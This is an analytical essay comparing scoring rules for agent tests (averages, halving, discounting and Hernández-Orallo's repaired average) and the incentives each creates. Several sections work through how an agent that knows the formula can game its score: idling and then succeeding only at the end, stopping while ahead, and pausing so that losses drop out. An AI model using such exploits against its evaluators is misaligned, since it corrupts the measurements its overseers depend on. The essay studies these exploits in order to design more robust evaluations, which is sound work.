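Legg and Veness ran several agents in trials of up to 100,000 cycles. In the longest trials, the highest score went to MC-AIXI, an agent that builds a complex model of its environment and plans ahead. All the learning agents scored lower in shorter trials because they had less time to learn. The other agents stayed in the same order, but MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its model takes so long to learn. Dividing by the number of interactions stops an agent from scoring higher merely because it had more turns, but a short test still puts a slow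 learner at a disadvantage.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe considered multiplying the score by a correction that would depend on the number of interactions and the complexity of the environment. They thought the right correction would be hard to find and would cause permanent disagreement. Their anytime test adapts to the agent instead. It starts with simple environments and very little time in each, then gives more and more time, and moves to harder environments when the agent does well.

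Whether early mistakes should count depends on what the examiner wants to know. If an agent does real work while it learns, its mistakes harm the people relying on it. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* therefore averages over the whole deployment, to measure the benefit of learning throughout and not only how good the agent is at the end. Equal weights are right for that purpose, and also for Hernández-Orallo's. He counts the early steps so that agents can't gain by starting badly and then showing an impressive improvement.

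An examiner who mainly wants to know the agent's present skill can discard the rewards from a warm-up period. Without its first 80 steps, the slow explorer's average is 1. But the examiner usually doesn't know beforehand how long an agent will take to learn, and 80 steps would be too short for one that needs a thousand. Discarding those steps also removes the evidence of which agent learned fastest. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe recommend a warm-up for the environment, in which a random agent runs for a while before the test to clear out any odd behavior at the start.

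Averaging only the most recent rewards avoids having to say when learning ends. With a window of 20 steps, the explorer scores 1 at step 100, because all of its exploring happened before the window. Backward discounting with a factor closer to 1 than the 1/2 used in halving has a similar effect, but it reduces the weight of older rewards gradually. It also needs less memory, because the examiner keeps only the running total and the sum of the weights instead of the latest 20 rewards.

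Both of these replies give up some accuracy. The table below shows how often several scores misrank the 70% and 50% agents after 100 steps, counting a tie as half a mistake. The last column gives the number of failures it takes for the score to fall from 1 to 0.5 or below when an agent succeeds 100 times in a row and then fails every time.

| Score | Misranks the two agents | Failures needed |
|---|---|---|
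| Average of all rewards | 0.2% | 100 |
| Backward discounting by 0.99 | 0.25% | 49 |
| Average of the latest 20 rewards | 10% | 10 |
| Backward discounting by 0.9 | 10% | 7 |
| Halving | 30% | 1 |

In this example, a factor of 0.99 looks like a good compromise. It detects the breakdown in about half the time the plain average takes and is almost as reliable. The comparison would change in a much longer test, because the average would keep getting more precise while the discounted score would level off at the accuracy of about 200 rewards. Halving, at the far end of the range, reacts immediately, but a single failure by a healthy agent affects it as much as the first sign of a breakdown.

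The examiner can also calculate the average after every round instead of only at the end. *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (2025) does this for a language model that accumulates experience and for the same model without it, running each version three times. If Aₜ is the average after t rounds, the reward in round t is tAₜ − (t − 1)Aₜ₋₁. A reader with all the averages from a single run can therefore recover every reward in order and apply any other scoring rule, which the final average alone doesn't allow.

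An examiner can also measure present skill separately. *EVAL* (2025), which introduces an algorithm for learning to maximize average reward, pauses training every 1,000 steps and tests the agent over ten episodes, in which the agent takes the action it currently considers best. Each score is still a plain average, taken over the ten episodes and then over twenty training runs with different random starting points, but early mistakes don't affect later scores. This method takes extra interactions and requires an agent whose learning the examiner can switch off. That is easy with a program, but a chimpanzee or a person will go on learning during the test.

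## Which rule gives an agent reason to keep acting well?

An agent that knows the scoring rule and wants a high score may try harder at some steps than at others. Suppose the agent must act at every step, so it can't protect a good score by stopping or slowing down. Suppose also that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the agent tries to maximize its expected final score.

### What one lapse costs

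If the agent earns 0 at a step where it could have earned 1, and the mistake doesn't affect its other rewards, its average over a test of n steps falls by 1/n. In a 100-step test, a mistake lowers the average by 0.01 whether it happens at step 3 or step 100.

Under the halved running total, a lapse followed by k more steps lowers the final score by 2⁻ᵏ, because that is the weight the missing reward would have had by the end. The highest attainable score is just under 2, so a lapse at the last step lowers the score by about half of the attainable total, and a lapse one step earlier lowers it by about a quarter. If ten more steps follow, the lapse lowers the score by 1/1,024, or about 0.05% of the attainable total.

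Dividing the halved running total by 2 puts the two rules on the same scale. In a 100-step test, a lapse then lowers the score more under halving than under the average only if it happens in the last six steps. In a 1,000-step test, this is true only of the last nine. A lapse at any earlier step loses the agent more under the average, although in a long test the loss is small under either rule.

Halving therefore lets an agent score very well by succeeding only at the end. An agent that knows a test has 100 steps could deliberately idle for the first 90, succeed at the last ten and still receive 99.9% of the attainable score, although its average would be only 0.1. But a good start doesn't protect an agent that slackens later, and an agent that fails early because it is still learning loses almost nothing.

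The difference is even sharper if the agent only has to reach a pass mark, say 0.5 on a test of 100 steps where every reward is 0 or 1. Under the average, an agent with 50 successes has already passed, and an agent with 51 failures can no longer pass, so neither has any reason to keep trying. If the examiner instead divides the halved running total by the sum of its weights, a success on the last step always gives a score above 0.5 and a failure there always gives one below. No agent can be sure of passing before the end, but the first 99 steps have no effect on the outcome.

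Acting well may also take effort. Suppose the effort needed to earn 1 instead of 0 at a step is worthwhile only if it adds more than 0.002 to the final score, where a perfect score is 1. Under the average, each success adds 0.01 in a 100-step test, so the agent should make the effort at every step. In a 1,000-step test each success adds only 0.001, so it should never make the effort. Under halving, it should make the effort only in the last eight steps, however long the test is.

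Online sellers face a similar choice. Fan, Tan and Whinston (2005), in *Evaluation and Design of Online Cooperative Feedback Mechanisms for Reputation Management*, model a seller whose buyers leave a rating of 1 for an honest sale and −1 for a dishonest one. Buyers pay a price proportional to the seller's average rating so far. Being honest in sale t instead of cheating raises the average by 2/t just after that sale, by 2/(t + 1) after the next one, and so on. If v is the price a seller with perfect ratings would get and δ is the seller's discount factor, the future gain from one honest sale is

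2v × (δ/t + δ²/(t + 1) + δ³/(t + 2) + …)

This gain shrinks as t grows, while the money saved by cheating stays the same, so the seller is honest up to some point and then cheats. For example, if v is 100, honesty costs 20 more per sale and δ is 0.9, the seller stays honest for about 80 sales.

Fan and colleagues propose exponential smoothing, which gives recent ratings the most weight, to keep sellers honest. If the market replaced the average in this example with a score that moves halfway to each new rating, an honest sale at any point in the seller's career would be worth about 164 in future income, far more than the 20 it costs.

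The comparison with a test is limited because a seller profits from its score after every sale, while an agent in a test gets only one score, at the end. A seller about to abandon an account will cheat in the last sale because the resulting rating can't affect any later price. In a test, the last step still counts toward the score, and under halving it counts more than any other step.

### Why "eternal agents are lazy"

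Long averages can also encourage an agent to postpone useful work. Hernández-Orallo sums up the problem as "eternal agents are lazy", paraphrasing "Immortal agents are lazy" from *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006).

Hutter describes an agent that can choose between actions a and b. It gets its only reward the first time it chooses b. If it does so at step k, the reward is (k − 1)/k, which is 0.5 at step 2 and 0.9 at step 10. In a test of m steps, the agent does best by waiting until step m to choose b, so an agent that plans for an endless test never chooses b and never gets a reward.

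In this example, the agent loses nothing by waiting, as long as it chooses b before the end. Suppose instead that choosing b at step k gives the agent (k − 1)/k at that step and every later one, so that it loses a reward for each step it waits. In a 99-step test, it should choose b at step 10, for an average of about 0.82. In a 9,999-step test, it should wait until step 100, for an average of 0.98. In general, the best step at which to choose b is about the square root of the test's length.

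If the test never ends, an agent that chooses b at step k has a long-run average of (k − 1)/k, because the zeros from any finite wait have no effect on an infinite average. Waiting one step longer always gives a higher value, so there is no best time to choose b. An agent that waits forever gets an average of 0.

In the finite versions, an agent that waits gains more reward later than it gives up, and the average correctly includes what it gives up. The nine idle steps in the 99-step test count as nine zeros. Hernández-Orallo wants the measure to take procrastination into account rather than prevent it, and a finite average does take it into account.

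Under halving, the agent in the 99-step test would do best to wait much longer and choose b at step 88, because the early zeros would have almost no weight by the end and the agent would gain a slightly higher reward in the steps that count. Its average reward would be only 0.12.

An agent can also procrastinate because it doesn't look far enough ahead. In Hutter's original example, suppose the agent always plans for the current step and the next one. Choosing b at the next step gives a slightly higher reward than choosing it now, so the agent decides to wait. One step later it makes the same comparison and waits again, and it never collects anything. The agent's planning causes this, rather than the examiner's rule. An agent that planned for the last step of a finite test would choose b there.

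### Giving up a reward now to earn more later

Suppose an agent can give up a reward of 1 now, for instance to try out a new method, and then receive 0.3 more at every later step. If L steps remain after the current one, total reward changes by 0.3L − 1. The average over all n steps changes by this amount divided by n, so the exchange raises the average when L is at least 4.

Under the halved running total, the lost reward would have had weight 2⁻ᴸ by the end. The L later gains have weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which add up to 2 − 2¹⁻ᴸ. The investment therefore pays if

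0.3 × (2 − 2¹⁻ᴸ) > 2⁻ᴸ

With one step left, the gain is 0.3 and the loss is 0.5. With two left, the gain is 0.45 and the loss is 0.25, so two steps are enough.

If we count from the current step, forward halving gives the lost reward weight 1 and the later gains weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. These later weights never add up to more than 1, so the agent can't get back more than 0.3 however long the test lasts.

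| Steps left | Change in total reward | Change in halved running total | Change under forward halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.7 | −0.2 | −0.85 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.78 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.74 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.72 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.6 | −0.70 |

A forward discount factor closer to 1 would change the last result. With a factor of 0.9, the later weights can add up to 9, and the investment is worthwhile if at least five steps are left.

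Halving encourages investment, but it can encourage too much. If the gain were 0.01 per later step instead of 0.3, the agent would need more than 100 further steps to raise its total or average, but only six to raise its score under halving. With six steps left, it could raise that score by giving up a reward of 1 to gain a total of 0.06. An examiner who wants agents to learn may not mind, but one who cares about the work done during the test probably should.

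### When the agent doesn't know when the test will end

So far we have assumed that the agent knows how many steps are left. If it doesn't, it can't time a burst of effort for the final steps, because any step could be the last.

Suppose that after each step the test continues with probability q, and that the agent can neither influence nor foresee the end. Let rᵢ be the reward the agent expects at step i if the test gets that far. The test ends right after step n with probability (1 − q)qⁿ⁻¹, because it has to continue n − 1 times and then stop. In that case rᵢ has weight 1/2ⁿ⁻ⁱ in the halved running total. Adding up over every possible last step from i onward gives rᵢ an expected weight of

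(1 − q)qⁱ⁻¹ × (1 + q/2 + q²/4 + …) = qⁱ⁻¹ × (1 − q)/(1 − q/2)

The fraction on the right is the same for every step, so the expected halved running total is

(1 − q)/(1 − q/2) × (r₁ + qr₂ + q²r₃ + …)

For total reward, rᵢ counts in full if the test reaches step i, which has probability qⁱ⁻¹. The expected total is therefore the sum in the second pair of brackets. The expected halved running total differs from it only by a constant factor, about 0.18 when q is 0.9, so the same policies maximize both.

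The best policy depends on q, not on the halving. The same argument works for any other backward discount factor, including 0, which leaves only the last reward. The weights are the same as in forward discounting with discount factor q, which is why people often cite an unknown lifetime as a reason to discount.

The agent cares most about the next reward, even though halving gives the latest rewards the most weight, because it is sure of reaching only the current step. Each later step would matter just as much if the test got that far, but the further ahead a step is, the less likely the test is to reach it.

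Under both scores, the agent should now make the investment in the previous example if 0.3q/(1 − q) is greater than 1, which means q must be above about 0.77. Hutter's original agent also stops procrastinating. At q = 0.9, it should choose b at step 4, because the slightly higher reward for further waiting no longer makes up for the risk that the test will end first.

The result holds exactly for the plain halved running total and for the version that halves after adding each reward. If the examiner divides by the sum of the weights, the first few steps get somewhat more weight because the divisor is smaller in a short test.

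#### Paying people for the last round

Experimental economists use this kind of ending to study games that could go on forever. In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021), a computer rolls a 100-sided die after each round, and the game continues with a probability of 75%. Only the last round of each game counts toward a participant's payment. This favors recent rewards even more than halving does, but participants still have to treat each round as one that may count.

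*A note on payments in the lab for infinite horizon dynamic games* (Chandrasekhar and Xandri, 2022) proves that paying for the last round gives participants the same preferences as a forward-discounted game, whatever their attitude to risk. Paying for every round has this effect only if participants care only about expected money. Otherwise, the money they have already earned can change how they play the remaining rounds. So the equivalence between total reward and the halved running total also depends on the agent wanting the highest expected score, and it can fail if, for instance, the agent only wants to pass.

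#### The average when the end is unknown

The average gives the agent different incentives. If the test ends after step n, each reward has weight 1/n, so the expected weight of rᵢ is

wᵢ = (1 − q)qⁱ⁻¹ × (1/i + q/(i + 1) + q²/(i + 2) + …)

The sum in brackets gets smaller as i grows, so these weights fall faster than qⁱ⁻¹. The table compares the two sets of weights at q = 0.9, each scaled to add up to 1.

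| Step | Total or halved running total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.256 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.156 |
| 5 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.024 |
| 20 | 0.014 | 0.005 |

The first reward gets more than a quarter of the weight because it will make up the whole average if the test ends after one step, half of it if the test ends after two, and so on. An agent scored by its average should therefore turn down the investment at step 1, because it would lose 0.256 and gain only 0.3 × 0.744, or 0.223. It should accept from step 2 onward. It should also choose b at step 2 in Hutter's example, two steps earlier than an agent scored by its total. The chance that the test will end at any moment makes an agent scored by its average impatient at the start, whereas an endless test would reward it for waiting forever.

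Economists create the same incentives when they pay participants for one round chosen at random, since the expected payment is then the average over rounds. In *Payment schemes in infinite-horizon experimental games* (2012), Sherstyuk, Tarui and Saijo predict that this makes people favor the present, and their experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas support the prediction. Chandrasekhar and Xandri calculate that at q = 0.9, participants give the future only about 30% of the weight they should in the first round, and still only about two thirds in round 10.

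The term "average payoff" can make this difference easy to miss. *Stochastic ultimatum game* (Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty, 2026) uses the term for the expected total divided by the expected number of rounds, which gives the weights in the middle column of the table. An examiner who instead divides each test's total by its length gets the weights in the last column.

The agent's early impatience fades as the test goes on, but its actions also affect its score less, which Chandrasekhar and Xandri call asymptotic indifference. For an agent that earns the same reward at every step, with q = 0.9, only 44% of the expected average at step 10 comes from the current and future steps. Under halving, this share never falls below about 91%.

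The effect of a lapse on the score follows the same pattern. On a scale where a perfect score is 1, a lapse at step 1 lowers the expected average by 0.256. If the test reaches step 10, a lapse there lowers it by 0.063, and at step 100 by 0.009. Under halving, a lapse lowers the expected score by about 0.09 at any step the test reaches. An agent that would rather avoid effort therefore has more reason to keep trying under halving than under the average from step 6 onward.

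#### Two limits of the equivalence

The total and the halved running total give the same incentives only if the chance of continuing stays constant. Suppose the test is equally likely to end after any step from 1 to 100. Under the total, the first step has 100 times the expected weight of the last, because the agent is sure to reach the first and has only a 1% chance of reaching the last. The first step has only twice the weight of the last under halving, and about 519 times the weight under the average. An agent that knows the test can't go past step 100 should therefore plan quite differently under each rule.

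The equivalence also concerns expected scores, and it can mislead someone who compares individual scores. Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2023), in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, simulate players who meet repeatedly and can give up some of their own payoff to help their partner. From time to time, a player compares its payoff with another player's and may copy that player's strategy. When players compared expected payoffs over all their games, they cooperated 52% of the time if the partner gained three times what the helper gave up, and 98% of the time if the partner gained ten times as much. When they compared only their payoffs from the latest round, the rates were 37% and 51%.

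Suppose a player who helps loses 1 point and the partner gains 10. Two players who always help each other get 9 points per round. A player who never helps, and whose partner helps in the last round with probability 0.6, expects only 6 points from that round. But this player gets 10 points 60% of the time, so anyone who compares only last-round payoffs will usually think that refusing to help works better. Cooperation rates came close to those for full memory once players compared two or three recent payoffs.

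## Can an agent win by stopping while it is ahead?

So far the agent has had to act at every step. In a test that runs for a period of clock time, it can also choose when to act, and it can stop altogether. One student in Hernández-Orallo's classroom example takes advantage of this by guessing very fast until an answer comes back right, and then doing no more exercises.

Suppose this student has a 1% chance of guessing right, like the one who answered 5,000 exercises at random. If the first correct answer comes at exercise N, the student's average is 1/N. N is usually large, but a lucky student who first guesses right on the third exercise finishes with an average of 1/3. The expected average is 0.01 × ln(100)/0.99, or about 0.047, which is nearly five times what the student would get by guessing until time ran out.

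### How much stopping is worth

Balancing the environment so that a random agent's expected reward is 0 doesn't solve this problem. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an agent that acts fast and at random until its average rises above some threshold, such as 0, and then stops. Hernández-Orallo calls it an opportunistic fast random agent.

Suppose each reward is 1 or −1 with equal chances, independently of the others, and the agent stops the first time its average is positive. It has then had one more reward of 1 than of −1. If k of its rewards were −1, it has acted 2k + 1 times and its average is 1/(2k + 1).

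Half the time the first reward is good, and the agent stops with an average of 1. It stops after three steps only if its rewards are −1, 1, 1, which has probability 1/8. Two sequences make it stop after five steps, with a combined probability of 1/16. The expected average is therefore

1/2 × 1 + 1/8 × 1/3 + 1/16 × 1/5 + 5/128 × 1/7 + …

Propp (2026), in *Estimating π with a Coin*, finds the exact value for the same problem with coins, where a player tosses until heads outnumber tails and records the share of heads. The number of sequences that end after 2k + 1 tosses is the Catalan number (2k choose k)/(k + 1), and each has probability 1/2²ᵏ⁺¹. The share of heads is (k + 1)/(2k + 1). In the product of these three terms, the factor k + 1 cancels, and the sum over all k is half the power series for arcsin(1). The expected share of heads is therefore π/4. With rewards of 1 and −1, the average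 reward is twice the share of good rewards minus 1, so the agent's expected average reward is π/2 − 1, or about 0.57.

The opportunistic agent gets a good reward only half the time, but an agent that never stopped would have to get one 78.5% of the time to match its average.

Stopping while ahead raises the agent's expected average because the average is the total reward divided by the number of interactions. If the agent can act at most n times, its expected total is still 0, since the next reward has an expected value of 0 whenever the agent decides to take it. The lucky runs end with a total of 1, and the unlucky ones end with losses that balance them. But the lucky runs are mostly short, so the examiner divides their gains by a small number and the losses by n.

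The agent does need enough time or speed. If pₙ is the probability that it has been ahead at some point in the first n interactions, the unlucky runs subtract pₙ/n from its expected average. This gives the following values:

| Interactions available | Chance of getting ahead | Expected average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 75% | 0.49 |
| 100 | 92% | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 97% | 0.57 |

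A robot that presses a button ten times a second makes 100 attempts in ten seconds, enough to get most of the benefit. A person who acts every four seconds would need almost seven minutes to make as many. Some runs take extremely long. An agent betting on a fair coin eventually gets ahead with probability 1, but the expected number of steps before it does is infinite (Bruss and Paindaveine, 2025, *Win Rates at First-Passage Times for Biased Simple Random Walks*).

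Hernández-Orallo gives the expected reward as 0.79 × 2 − 1 = 0.58, citing Ferguson's *Optimal Stopping and Applications* (2004), a text on when to take an action so as to maximize an expected payoff. Ferguson describes a player who watches tosses of a fair coin, can stop at any time, and receives the share of heads so far. The 0.79 is the player's expected share under a better rule than stopping as soon as heads are ahead. *Rigorous computer analysis of the Chow-Robbins game* (Häggström and Wästlund, 2012) puts the best possible expected share between 0.79295 and 0.79296, which corresponds to an average reward of about 0.586. The strategy Hernández-Orallo describes, with a threshold of 0, stops as soon as heads are ahead and gets 0.571.

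The two rules differ when the lead is small compared with the number of tosses. The best player stops after one head and no tails, or after five heads and three tails, but goes on after two heads and one tail. In rewards, stopping after two good ones and a bad one gives 0.333, while playing on is worth at least 0.338. Medina and Zeilberger (2009), in *An Experimental Mathematics Perspective on the Old, and still Open, Question*, find that playing on is better here only if the game can last at least 51 tosses. They assume that a player who runs out of tosses while behind gets credit for an even record. An agent in Hernández-Orallo's setting doesn't know how much time is left, so it can't calculate this finely, and it would gain only about 0.015 if it could.

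Always waiting for a bigger lead would be a mistake. By Bruss and Paindaveine's formulas, an agent that waits until it is two ahead expects an average of 0.39, and one that waits until it is three ahead expects 0.29.

### Good agents, pass marks and examiners

Competent agents can also raise their scores by stopping while ahead. If an agent gets a good reward 75% of the time, its average over a long test is about 0.5. If it stopped the first time it was ahead, its expected average would be 0.81, according to the same formulas, and the test would last only two interactions on average. Stopping therefore shrinks the difference between this agent and a random one from 0.5 to 0.24. If only the random agent stops this way, it scores higher than the competent one, with 0.57 against 0.5.

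Early stopping is a worse problem when the agent is scored against a pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is an average of 0.2. A random agent that has to act 200 times passes about 0.3% of the time. If it can stop as soon as it reaches the mark, it passes 78% of the time, according to Medina and Zeilberger's figures for a coin. With a pass mark of 0.4, it still passes 61% of the time.

The same bias appears if the examiner decides when to stop. Ferguson mentions an experimenter who knows that a success rate is 1/2 but wants the estimate to be as high as possible. An honest examiner can introduce the bias by accident. METR (2026) discusses comparing AI agents by the least they can spend to reach a target score. If an examiner measures this at the first moment a single noisy run reaches the target, a lucky streak will make the agent look cheap. METR also describes reporting the score at a high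 level of spending, where spending more no longer helps. An early lucky streak then matters much less, though this measure isn't well defined if the score never levels off.

An examiner could also require a minimum number of interactions. Häggström and Wästlund prove a bound on what a player can gain by choosing when to stop, even if the player can foresee every later coin toss. Applied to rewards, the bound means that an agent with an even record after n interactions can't expect to raise its average by more than half the square root of π/n, which is 0.089 at n = 100 and 0.009 at n = 10,000. A random agent that must act at least 100 times before it can stop has an expected average below 0.13. Requiring a minimum is a simple remedy when the examiner knows roughly how fast the agents are, but Hernández-Orallo wants to test agents of any speed, and a slow one might not reach the minimum.

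### Counting only part of the history

Hernández-Orallo first considers changing the weights of fast and slow actions. If slow actions counted for more, an agent that was sure of its next action would delay it as long as possible. If fast actions counted for more, fast but mediocre agents would score well again, and agents would still benefit from stopping.

His proposal is the average reward with diminishing history. If the agent has completed n interactions, the last of them at time tₙ, and the test ends at time τ, the examiner averages only the first n* rewards, where

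n* = ⌊n × tₙ/τ⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. Suppose an agent finishes 20 interactions in 10 seconds and then does nothing. If the test ends at 40 seconds, n* is 20 × 10/40 = 5, so the examiner averages only the first five rewards. If it ends at 20 seconds, the first ten count. If it runs past 200 seconds, none count, and the score is 0 if we treat an empty history the same way as for the plain average.

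An agent that acts at a steady rate loses very little. Between its nth action and the next one, n* is n − 1, so the examiner ignores only the latest reward.

Losing even one reward ruins the opportunistic agent's plan. It stopped the first time its average was positive, so its average was 0 or below at every earlier point. As soon as any time passes after its last action, the final good reward drops out, and the agent's score can't be positive. An agent that stopped with a larger lead would keep a positive score for a while, but would eventually lose it too.

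Hernández-Orallo states four theorems and a lemma about stopping and timing, and leaves the proofs to an extended report. Under the plain average, a random agent in some balanced environments can use a stopping policy to expect a positive average in every test longer than a certain time, without knowing when the test will end (Theorem 1). Under the repaired average, no random agent that eventually stops can keep a positive expected score in any balanced environment as the test time grows without limit (Theorem 2). If a random agent acts at a constant rate, its repaired score tends to 0 in every balanced environment, whatever stopping policy it adds (Theorem 3).

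Theorem 1 covers only some balanced environments, because stopping while ahead does not help in all of them. Suppose the agent has two buttons, and its first press determines whether it gets 1 or −1 at every step from then on. A random agent's expected reward is 0 at every step, so the environment is balanced. The opportunistic agent stops with an average of 1 half the time and is stuck at −1 the other half, so stopping gains it nothing.

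This environment also gives a counterexample to Theorem 3 as worded. Suppose an agent presses at random at a constant rate and stops only if it gets −1. With probability 1/2 it keeps collecting 1s and its repaired score tends to 1; otherwise it stops and its score tends to 0. Its expected score therefore tends to 1/2, not to 0 as the theorem implies. The theorem holds if the decision to stop doesn't depend on the rewards, or if the rewards are independent of one another. Theorem 2 isn't affected, because this agent doesn't always stop.

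### Pausing instead of stopping

An agent can also exploit the repaired average by choosing when to act. By Lemma 4, under any scoring rule, an agent that looks only one action ahead should wait exactly as long as its current score is higher than the score it expects after its next action.

For the plain average with independent rewards, the lemma yields the opportunistic agent. A random agent with total reward S after n interactions has an average of S/n and an expected average of S/(n + 1) after the next one. If S is positive, acting lowers the expected average, so the agent should wait forever. If S is negative, acting raises it, so the agent should act at once.

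Under the repaired average, an agent's current score changes during a pause because the latest rewards drop out first. Suppose an agent acts once a second and earns 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1. Its plain average is 0. If it then pauses until 12 seconds, the repaired average counts only the first three rewards, which gives a perfect score of 1. When the agent acts again, the average includes the losses again.

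A random agent can even plan for this. Suppose its first reward, at one second, is 1. It then acts at 2, 4 and 12 seconds, and waits. The examiner counts the first three rewards if the test ends by 16 seconds, the first two if it ends by 24, and only the first if it ends between 24 and 48. In that last period the agent scores 1, whatever it got from its other actions. If its first reward is −1, it keeps acting once a second, and its expected average is only slightly below 0 by then. Overall, it expects a score of about 0.48 from a test that ends in that period. If it acts again at 48 seconds and waits until 240, it can do equally well in a test that ends in the second half of that wait, and it can continue this way however long the test lasts.

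This shows that the repair can fail badly against an agent that knows the formula. It doesn't contradict Theorems 2 and 3, because the agent neither stops for good nor acts at a constant rate. But the agent makes only four attempts in 48 seconds, so the trick isn't much use to an agent that could learn by acting more often.

Hernández-Orallo accepts that the repair only reduces the problem. By Theorem 5, no timing policy is best in every balanced environment. He concludes that examiners must treat timing as part of an agent's behavior, and that good timing can even help distinguish good agents from bad ones. This is reasonable if an agent has to learn from the environment when to wait. In the last example, however, the agent learned nothing about the environment and needed to know only the scoring formula.

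The formula can also penalize an agent that pauses for a legitimate reason. For example, it may need more time for each decision as its history grows. If tₙ grows like n², the penalty is mild, because the repaired average never ignores more than about two interactions. Hernández-Orallo warns that n* will typically go to zero between interactions if the time more than doubles from one action to the next, as it might with an exponential algorithm. That is too pessimistic when the time only doubles, since n* then falls to about half of n before the next action. It reaches zero only if the agent waits until after time n × tₙ.

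Another approach is to let the environment keep running without waiting for the agent. *A Measure of Real-Time Intelligence* (2013) proposes a measure in which the environment can change at any step of the agent's computation, so slow thinking affects the result without a separate correction. If rewards keep arriving, an agent can't keep its record from changing by no longer acting. But Hernández-Orallo requires an environment that waits for the agent, because one that moves at its own pace may be too fast for some agents and too slow for others.

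### Halving by the interaction or by the clock

The halved running total changes only when the agent acts, so stopping freezes it. It is much easier to exploit than the average because old losses soon lose almost all their weight under halving, whereas they keep lowering the average. A random agent can keep acting until it has a lucky streak, then stop.

If the examiner divides the halved running total by the sum of its weights, a perfect score is 1. After five good rewards in a row, this score is at least 0.94, no matter what came before. A random agent needs 62 interactions on average to get such a streak, or about six seconds at ten presses a second. In a thirty-second test, it would get one more than 99% of the time. A streak of ten takes 2,046 interactions on average and gives a score of at least 0.998. Under the plain average, the same agent gets only 0.586 with the best stopping rule.

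Halving at each interaction also discourages a good agent from acting. If its expected reward is m, acting changes an undivided total of ρ to an expected ρ/2 + m, which is lower than ρ whenever ρ is above 2m. Ferguson analyzes a similar problem in the chapter *Applications. Markov Models*, where a burglar loses everything stolen so far if caught. If each burglary succeeds with probability β and the average haul is h, the burglar should retire once the loot reaches βh/(1 − β). With a 90% chance of success, that is nine average hauls. In both problems, continuing reduces or risks the whole accumulated sum, so the expected loss grows with the sum until it outweighs the next gain.

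The examiner could instead halve the total at fixed intervals of clock time, say once a second. A total of 1.9 then falls to about 0.002 after ten seconds without action, so an agent can't keep a high score by stopping after a lucky streak. If the rewards are independent and a random agent expects 0 from each, no timing policy can give it a positive expected score, because it must choose when to act before it sees each reward, and how much the reward later fades depends only on the clock. In this respect, halving by the clock works better than the repaired average.

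However, a pause also erases a bad record. A total of −1.9 rises to −0.002 after the same ten seconds, so an agent that has done badly and expects to keep doing badly should stop. An examiner who sees only the score can't distinguish this agent from one that never acted.

Speed also becomes a problem again. An agent that earns 1 once a second has a total of at most 2, while a robot that averages only 1/2 per press but presses ten times a second has a total of about 7.5. Dividing by the sum of the weights would correct for speed, but the score would again freeze during a pause, because all the weights shrink by the same factor and the ratio doesn't change.

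Diminishing history would help more. The examiner could keep halving at each interaction but calculate the score from only the first n* rewards. If an agent completed its streak of five at the 62nd interaction, after 6.2 seconds, and then stopped, the score at 7 seconds would count only the first 54 interactions and exclude the whole streak. The agent could still pause to hide recent losses, as it can with the average.

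### Twelve criteria

Hernández-Orallo compares the scoring rules on twelve criteria. The table gives his answers for three rules in balanced environments. His comparison doesn't include the halved running total, so the last column gives our answers for it on the same criteria. We assume that the total is halved at each interaction and that the result is divided by the sum of the weights.

| Criterion | Forward discounting | Average | Repaired average | Halved running total |
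|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Random agents get a central score, preferably 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Their score doesn't depend on test time or speed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Fast, mediocre agents can't score well | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. The rule works at unlimited speed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Better, slower agents beat worse, faster ones | Depends | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. With equal performance, faster agents score higher | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
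| 7. The first interactions matter as much as the rest | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 8. The score has fixed limits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9. The rule works if actions take longer and longer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10. Stopping doesn't pay | No | No | Yes | No |
| 11. Other timing policies don't pay | No | No | No | No |
| 12. The unit of time doesn't matter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Criteria met | 5 or 6 | 10 | 11 | 9 |

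The answers for halving concern expected scores. A random agent's expected reward is 0 at every step of a balanced environment, so its expected score is 0 under any fixed weights. Acting faster adds rewards but doesn't raise the sum of the weights after division, so a fast, mediocre agent still has a mediocre expected score. The sixth criterion needs some interpretation, because an agent with a steady average gains nothing from speed under any of these rules except by luck. The answer can be yes only if a faster agent also gets further with its learning, and halving gives more credit for that than the average does.

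Halving by the clock without dividing would do much worse. It clearly meets criteria 1, 2, 6 and 10, and criterion 8 if there is a limit to how fast agents can act.

Forward discounting does surprisingly badly in this comparison. Hernández-Orallo groups it with the cumulative scores, but his definition divides the discounted sum by the sum of its weights. An agent that averages 0.1 at every step therefore has an expected score of 0.1 at any speed, and the time between its actions doesn't affect its score. Forward discounting should then also meet criteria 3, 4, 5 and 9, which would bring its total to nine criteria. It would tie with halving, which uses the same weights in reverse order, and the two rules would differ only on criteria 7 and 10.

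The tenth criterion is a fair test of a score for agents that set their own pace, and the repaired average deserves its advantage there, at least against agents that stop for good. The seventh criterion comes close to defining averaging. It suits Hernández-Orallo's purpose, because he doesn't want an agent to profit from a deliberately bad start. But an examiner who wants to know how good an agent is at the end of the test would want the opposite. Both discounting rules fail the seventh criterion as written, even though only one of them gives the early steps too much weight for that examiner's purpose.

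The list also omits criteria that an examiner might care about. One is whether chance affects the score less in a longer test, and the average would do much better than halving on this. Another is how soon the score shows that an agent has improved or broken down, and halving would do better on that. Counting yeses also gives all twelve criteria equal weight. But in a test with a fixed number of required actions, the agent can't stop, or act more often than its rivals, so most of the criteria about speed and timing no longer matter.

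## When do averaged and discounted scores agree in the long run?

An agent's average reward and its discounted reward can be far apart after a short test. Several theorems describe when the difference disappears if the agent runs forever. The most general, by Hutter, compares averaging with forward discounting and assumes almost nothing about the agent or its environment.

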